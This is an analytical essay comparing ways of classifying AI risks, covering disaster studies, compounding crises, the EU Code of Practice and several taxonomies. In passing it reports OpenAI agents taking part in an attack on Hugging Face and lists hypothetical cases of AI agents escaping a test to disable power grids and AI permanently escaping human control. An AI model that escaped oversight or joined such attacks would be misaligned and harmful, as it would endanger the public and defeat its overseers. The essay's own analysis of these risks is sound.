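Researchers have the most data on the link from catastrophe to emergency powers, and their results conflict. In *Storm Autocracies*, Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022) compared island countries with and without storms between 1950 and 2020. Storms strike at unpredictable times, which makes it easier to separate their effects from those of politics. The storms lowered a standard democracy score by about 4% in the following year.

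Rahman and colleagues argue that citizens accept tighter control in return for disaster relief. In 1930, a hurricane killed 2,000 people in the Dominican Republic less than a month after Rafael Trujillo became president. He organised prompt relief but also imposed martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. The study did not find the effect in the average coastal or landlocked country, so it may be limited to islands, where one storm can hit most of the country.

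*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite in 170 countries between 1960 and 2019. Freedom of expression and participation in civil society improved briefly after disasters, and the quality of elections did not change. After the Mexican earthquake of 1985, for example, criticism of an incompetent and corrupt response helped force the ruling party to recognise opposition groups. By contrast, *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly because emergency measures are hard to reverse.

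*Autocratization by Decree* looked at states of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under one, which would raise a 4% chance to 7%. An earlier version by Lührmann and Rooney (2019), *When Democracy has a Fever*, put the increase at 59% and warned that an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble. A leader who wants more power also has a good reason to declare an emergency.

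None of these studies concerns AI. An AI-assisted attack could affect democracy more than a storm does, because it would give a government more reason to read private messages or restrict the use of computers.

### Reducing one risk can increase another

Harm of one kind can sometimes reduce the risk of another. As Bales acknowledges, a dramatic accident could encourage careful regulation and so prevent other harms. The White House accord came two months after the Hugging Face attack, though it is unclear how much the attack contributed.

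Restraint may also be easier to agree on with fewer developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could eventually absorb private projects, which might reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to one. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further and says the partnership would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

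Forethought is more doubtful about a single project, and tentatively concludes that it would probably do more harm than good because of the power it would concentrate. Western developers would have less reason to race each other, but China might speed up in response. A larger American lead would leave more time for caution later, but a project founded to beat China might find it politically hard to slow down. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, but the target would be more valuable.

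Preventing misuse creates a similar conflict. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines how features built into AI chips could help officials check how developers use the chips. The same features could give a government extensive information about companies and citizens, and perhaps control over which AI work goes ahead. Hackers would also have a strong reason to attack the monitoring agency. Designers could add protections, and it is unclear how much surveillance the chips would add to the digital surveillance that already exists.

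CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes an extreme version of this danger, in which a minority trusted to keep AI safe uses it to make a totalitarian regime permanent.

Whether strict control is worthwhile depends on quantities that nobody knows. If it cut the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 2% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%, the combined risk would fall from about 6% to 5%. If the chance of tyranny rose to 5% instead, the combined risk would rise to about 7%.

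Kasirzadeh suggests that a central authority oversee the most advanced AI development, much as governments try to limit nuclear weapons, while a network of other bodies monitors particular sectors and shares its findings. This would limit what any one sector's regulator could control, but someone would still need to oversee the central authority.

### From compounding to catastrophe

AI harms can clearly worsen each other. Whether they could add up to a catastrophe depends on how strongly they do so. If each crisis causes an average of r further crises of the same size, a single crisis leads to a total of

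1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 1.25 crises if r is 0.2, two if r is 0.5, and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless something changes r.

Bales similarly says that feedback loops are most worrying if they weaken slowly, or not at all, with each cycle. Neither he nor Kasirzadeh estimates how strong the loops are. Their examples make it plausible that r is above zero, but a chain of crises is unstoppable only if r is at least 1. The disaster studies also disagree about whether a shock damages democracy.

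Bales expects harmful interactions to outweigh helpful ones in the scenarios he examines, but he chose those scenarios because things go badly wrong in them. Choosing scenarios this way is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it cannot show how likely they are.

Bales still adds to the general claim that troubles compound by identifying the capacity to respond as a point of vulnerability to many harms. Protecting that capacity could help even when nobody knows which crisis will come first. Spare hospital beds, for example, are useful after a cyberattack as well as in a pandemic. He would also make a special effort to prevent extreme concentrations of power, because they play a part in all three of his routes to catastrophe.

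## How the four classes compare with other classifications

Most precautions require deciding in advance which dangers to prepare for, but lists of AI risks differ widely. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues maintain a database of these lists at MIT, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). By March 2026 it held 1,725 entries from 74 lists.

Some of the differences are only in wording. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean protection from a model leaking personal details in its training data or protection from government surveillance. A company could stop the leaks without reducing the surveillance.

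### What makes a classification good

A good classification has one dividing principle, little overlap, few gaps, and classes that call for different action.

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) gives a strict version of the rules on overlap and gaps. It defines a taxonomy as a set of one or more dimensions, where everything the taxonomy covers has exactly one value in each. Classifying playing cards by suit and rank meets this standard, because every card except the joker has one suit and one rank. Sorting them into hearts, kings and cards below six does not, because the king of hearts would belong to two groups and the nine of spades to none.

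The right dimensions for a taxonomy depend on its purpose. Someone who needs a powerful computer might sort computers by processor and memory, while someone who cares about ease of use might sort them by how people interact with them. Nickerson and colleagues therefore aim for useful taxonomies, not correct ones. They want a taxonomy to be short but detailed enough to separate things that differ, two aims that conflict. It should also cover its whole subject, leave room for additions and help to explain what it sorts. They concede that a taxonomy could have all these qualities and still be of little use.

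*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) supports the requirement about action, arguing that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would put every harm in exactly one class without teaching anyone anything.

The four classes fail the strict test because displacement and concentration are outcomes, coordination failure is a cause, and tail risk is a degree of severity.

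### Five hard cases

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to help create a virus that kills 50 million people. The pandemic would be a tail risk, but that label doesn't identify who caused it or how anyone could have prevented it. If the model's developer cut its safety tests because a rival was about to release a similar model, the pandemic would also be the result of a coordination failure.

A coup in which a leader uses military robots belongs under concentration. It also involves displacement, because the robots replace soldiers who might refuse to take part. If such a coup is very unlikely, it is a tail risk as well.

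Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People then reversed the damage. Such a crash is a coordination failure if each firm sells to protect itself and they all lose as a result. If the programs behave alike because most firms bought them from one supplier, the crash also results from concentration, and adding suppliers might help.

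Mass unemployment is what people usually fear from displacement, but its class depends on how likely the forecaster thinks it is. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance that half of all workers lose their jobs within five years is describing a tail risk, while one who gives the same event a 60% chance is not.

The slow loss of human judgement fits the four classes worst. A doctor who follows an AI system's diagnoses for ten years might no longer be able to tell when it is wrong. She still has her job and her salary, so this is hardly displacement. If hospitals buy from many competing suppliers, there is little concentration of power either. It is a coordination failure if hospitals want their doctors to keep up their diagnostic skills but cannot spare the time while rivals save it. If the doctors simply find the system convenient, the case may belong to none of the four classes. Gradual disempowerment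 is also hard to place, because people can lose power without anyone else gaining it.

The simplest fix is to turn each of the four classes into a yes-or-no question. Each question then has exactly one answer for every event, which satisfies Nickerson and colleagues' definition and allows 16 combinations of answers.

| Event | Displacement? | Concentration? | Coordination failure? | Tail risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
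| Pandemic caused with a model that its developer released in a race | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlikely coup with military robots | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brief crash caused by many firms' trading programs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mass unemployment that most forecasters expected, with the gains going to a few owners | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Doctors who lose their judgement through convenience | No | No | No | No |
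| Hiring software that rejects people with a particular accent | No | No | No | No |

Overlaps are no longer a problem, since the answer can be yes to several questions for the same event. But the last two rows have the same answers and almost nothing else in common, so the four questions still don't capture some major differences.

### What the four classes leave out

Discrimination is the clearest omission from the four classes. If thousands of employers use software that rejects people with a particular accent, the harm is society-wide even if total employment stays the same and no company gains power. Uuk and colleagues include discrimination among their 13 categories of systemic risk, along with environmental damage, violations of fundamental rights, harm to non-humans and damage to public information. None of these five clearly fits any of the four classes.

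Some of them would fit under looser definitions of the classes. Pollution from data centres is a coordination failure if each company saves money by using dirty electricity but all would prefer a common limit. False information could count as concentration when a government spreads it to keep power. But large amounts of machine-written text could leave people unsure what to believe without helping any government or company.

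Damage to public information is probably the most serious gap, because voters and officials need reliable information to deal with every other risk. A fifth class could fill it, but it would be hard to decide where to stop. Further classes for discrimination, the environment and rights would soon make the list as long as Uuk and colleagues'.

Even long lists of AI risks leave some out. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the frameworks they examined covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. The 7% figure looks low now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

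### Other ways to sort the risks

Uuk and colleagues built their taxonomy from academic literature. They searched three databases, screened 1,452 unique documents, and kept 86. They list 50 sources of risk separately from the 13 categories of risk, which avoids much of the confusion between causes and outcomes. For example, the ability to automate jobs is a source, and the resulting disruption of the labour market is a risk. Dangerous development races are also listed as a source, which supports the view that coordination failure is mainly a cause. But the separation is incomplete, because arms races also appear in the description of the "Security" category.

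Uuk and colleagues based this first version on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed. They recorded the risks academics discuss without judging whether those risks are plausible, so a category's presence on the list is evidence that researchers worry about it, but not that the danger is real.

Critch and Russell sort risks by who is accountable, using a method that resembles the fault trees of safety engineers. They ask whether one identifiable group created the AI, whether that group expected it to have a major impact on society, whether they expected it to be dangerous, and whether they intended harm and, if so, were acting for a government. The answers lead to six types of risk, from "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is accountable, to weapons that governments build.

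These questions cover every case, but they can give surprising results. If the terrorist in the pandemic example used an ordinary company's model, the attack is classified by the company's conduct rather than the terrorist's. It counts as "worse than expected" if the company thought its model was safe, and as "willful indifference" if the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. This focus on the developer is useful to a court but less useful to police looking for terrorists.

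Critch and Russell's type for diffuse responsibility covers a risk that other lists can miss. In one of their stories, companies automate their management, then their engineering, and increasingly trade with other automated companies because these respond faster. Eventually mines, factories, builders and freight companies supply each other without needing human workers or customers. No company intends harm, but together they use up land and water that people need. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows why examining each company's AI separately might not be enough.

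Another common scheme sorts catastrophic AI risks by their immediate cause into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AI. These causes can occur in sequence. A race could lead a company to spend less on security, thieves could then steal its model, and a terrorist could use the stolen copy in an attack. Classifying the attack by its immediate cause alone would put it under malicious use and obscure the earlier chances to prevent it.

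Slattery and colleagues use two taxonomies so that they don't have to choose between causes and effects. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the AI's release. Each dimension also has an "other" value for mixed or unclear cases. The domain taxonomy sorts harms into seven areas, such as misinformation and misuse. Of these schemes, this one is closest to Nickerson and colleagues' ideal, though it achieves full coverage partly by putting risks it can't classify under "other". About 21% of the risks they coded fell under "other" because the source was unclear or involved both people and AI.

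The table uses mass unemployment to compare the schemes.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Groups | Where mass unemployment belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four classes | A mixture of outcome, cause and severity | 4 | Displacement |
| Uuk and colleagues | Area of harm, with a separate list of sources | 13 categories, 50 sources | Economy |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability of the AI's creators | 6 types | Usually diffusion of responsibility |
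| Immediate causes | What directly brings about the harm | 4 | AI races |
| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse, malfunction or widespread deployment | 3 | Systemic risks |
| Slattery and colleagues | Cause and, separately, area of harm | 27 causal combinations, 7 areas | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Type of harm, with some risks given priority | 4 specified risks and an open list of examples | Possibly economic security, one of the examples |

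### Is "structural" a category or a viewpoint?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective, but many people have since used "structural risk" to name a third category alongside misuse and accidents.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, argues that this causes confusion. The Uber crash involved engineers' mistakes as well as pressure from competitors, so it was both an accident and the result of structural causes. If any risk can be viewed structurally, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. According to the post, people can also define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they accept that its borders will be vague.

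Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommends that post as an introduction but claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. This is reasonable if he means that bad incentives would be an important cause of most AI catastrophes, but shares of risk measured this way can add up to more than 100%. Suppose the total risk is 10%, better incentives alone would cut it to 3%, and better engineering alone would cut it to 4%. Incentives then account for 70% of the risk and engineering for 60%. These shares overlap because many disasters would require both a careless company and a technical fault.

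Krueger's main concern is blame. He thinks calling a disaster an "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it "misuse" suggests that someone wanted it to happen. He expects most of the danger to come from people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Krueger's post that "accident" can invite blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He said "structural", by contrast, can sound as though nobody did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended distinguishing disasters that an AI's operators wanted from those they did not, arguing that newcomers often assume only deliberate misuse could be so destructive.

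A commenter on the "Clarifications" post suggested a scale from criminal law that separates the two issues better. It runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have expected. A company can be reckless under strong competitive pressure, so a structural cause does not necessarily excuse the company.

The viewpoint reading is more convincing, and it applies to coordination failure too. It is more useful to ask of every risk whether the parties could have avoided it by acting together than to keep a separate class for disasters with no other cause.

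### How labels affect companies' duties

The EU's Code of Practice shows that a classification can affect what companies do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is the part of the Code on systemic risk, specifies four risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
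- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies that follow the Code must always assess these four. They must also identify other systemic risks, and the chapter lists examples to consider, including concentration of power, economic security, discrimination and the environment. A company cannot skip cyberattacks, but it could conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to economic security.

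Listing a risk has practical consequences. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a company has to analyse each risk it identifies, test the model for it, and compare the result with limits it set in advance. The company should release the model only if every risk is acceptable.

Companies could often leave out job losses easily, because these may fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Code also uses. Under the Code, companies are also meant to consider whether a risk could materialise rapidly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or follow from the actions of a few people. An engineered pandemic could meet all four descriptions, while displacement that builds up over a decade might meet only some.

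The Code's focus on four specified risks is defensible because these are mainly risks that model developers can assess. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it helps people make a virus. It has no way to test whether a million employers will stop hiring juniors, and no power to raise unemployment benefits. The four risks are therefore not a complete list of what society should worry about.

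The Code is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to sign. Regulators presume that those who follow it comply with the AI Act, so they don't have to prove it another way. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support. Meta said it would not sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

### Overlapping lists and different responders

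Overlap does little harm in a checklist. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a danger under any one heading, and the danger appears under two, the chance of missing it both times is 9%, assuming the two reviews are independent.

Overlap between classes can cause serious double counting when people add up the results. Suppose an official estimates an expected loss of 40 from coordination failures and 60 from tail risks, but 30 of each comes from the same possible war. The total is 70, not 100. The official also cannot say what share of the danger belongs to each class without first deciding which class to count the war in.

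The best argument for the four classes is that different people can respond to each. Labour ministries can support workers who lose their jobs and help pay to train junior staff. Competition authorities can deal with a company that dominates its market, while courts and legislatures limit the power of political leaders. Tail risks require people who can prevent or contain an emergency, such as laboratory inspectors, public-health agencies and cyber-defence teams.

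Solving a coordination failure requires someone who can change the incentives of all the competitors together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set demanding conditions for this. The parties have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, and they need the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. A national regulator may be able to meet these conditions for companies, but governments have to meet them by agreement among themselves.

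In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Three measures stood out for all four risks, which casts some doubt on the idea that different risks need different measures.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks |
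| --- | --- |
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |

If the experts are right, regulators can require all three without first settling how to classify the risks. But the survey measured opinion, not results, and the experts had to assume that companies would carry out the measures well under competent regulators. All 27 measures were steps that AI developers could take, and the four risks did not include unemployment. An audit before release would do little for a translator who has already lost her job. The survey therefore suggests that AI developers can use the same basic precautions against many risks, but it isn't evidence that labour ministries and public-health agencies can.

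A grid that crosses cause with severity would be better than the four classes for adding up risks. An official could assign each event to one row by asking first whether someone intended the harm and, if not, whether a system or an organisation failed to work as intended. If the answer to both questions is no, the event goes in the bottom row. The examples in the grid are hypothetical.

| Cause | Recoverable | Catastrophic | Existential |
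| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone intends harm | Criminals use AI to extort money from a hospital | A terrorist releases an engineered virus | A coup leads to a permanent worldwide tyranny |
| Something fails | Faulty hiring software rejects people with a particular accent | AI agents escape from a test and disable power grids in many countries | AI systems permanently escape human control |
| Everything works as intended | Trading programs cause a brief market crash | Mass unemployment leads to the violent collapse of several governments | People gradually give up all important decisions and cannot take them back |

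Each event belongs in one cell, so officials could estimate the expected loss in each cell and add the results without counting anything twice. The grid also covers discrimination and the loss of human judgement, which the four classes leave out. Likelihood is estimated separately within each cell, so an event stays in the same cell when a forecaster revises its likelihood.

However, the grid is less helpful for deciding who should act. A brief market crash and a modest rise in unemployment would share a cell, although a stock exchange can halt trading within seconds and nobody can halt job losses that way. Adding the area of harm would separate them but create many more cells. For example, combining Slattery and colleagues' 27 causal combinations with their seven areas of harm gives 189. A government could instead use the small grid to compare how large the dangers are, and the four classes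 to check which ministry or agency is responsible for each.
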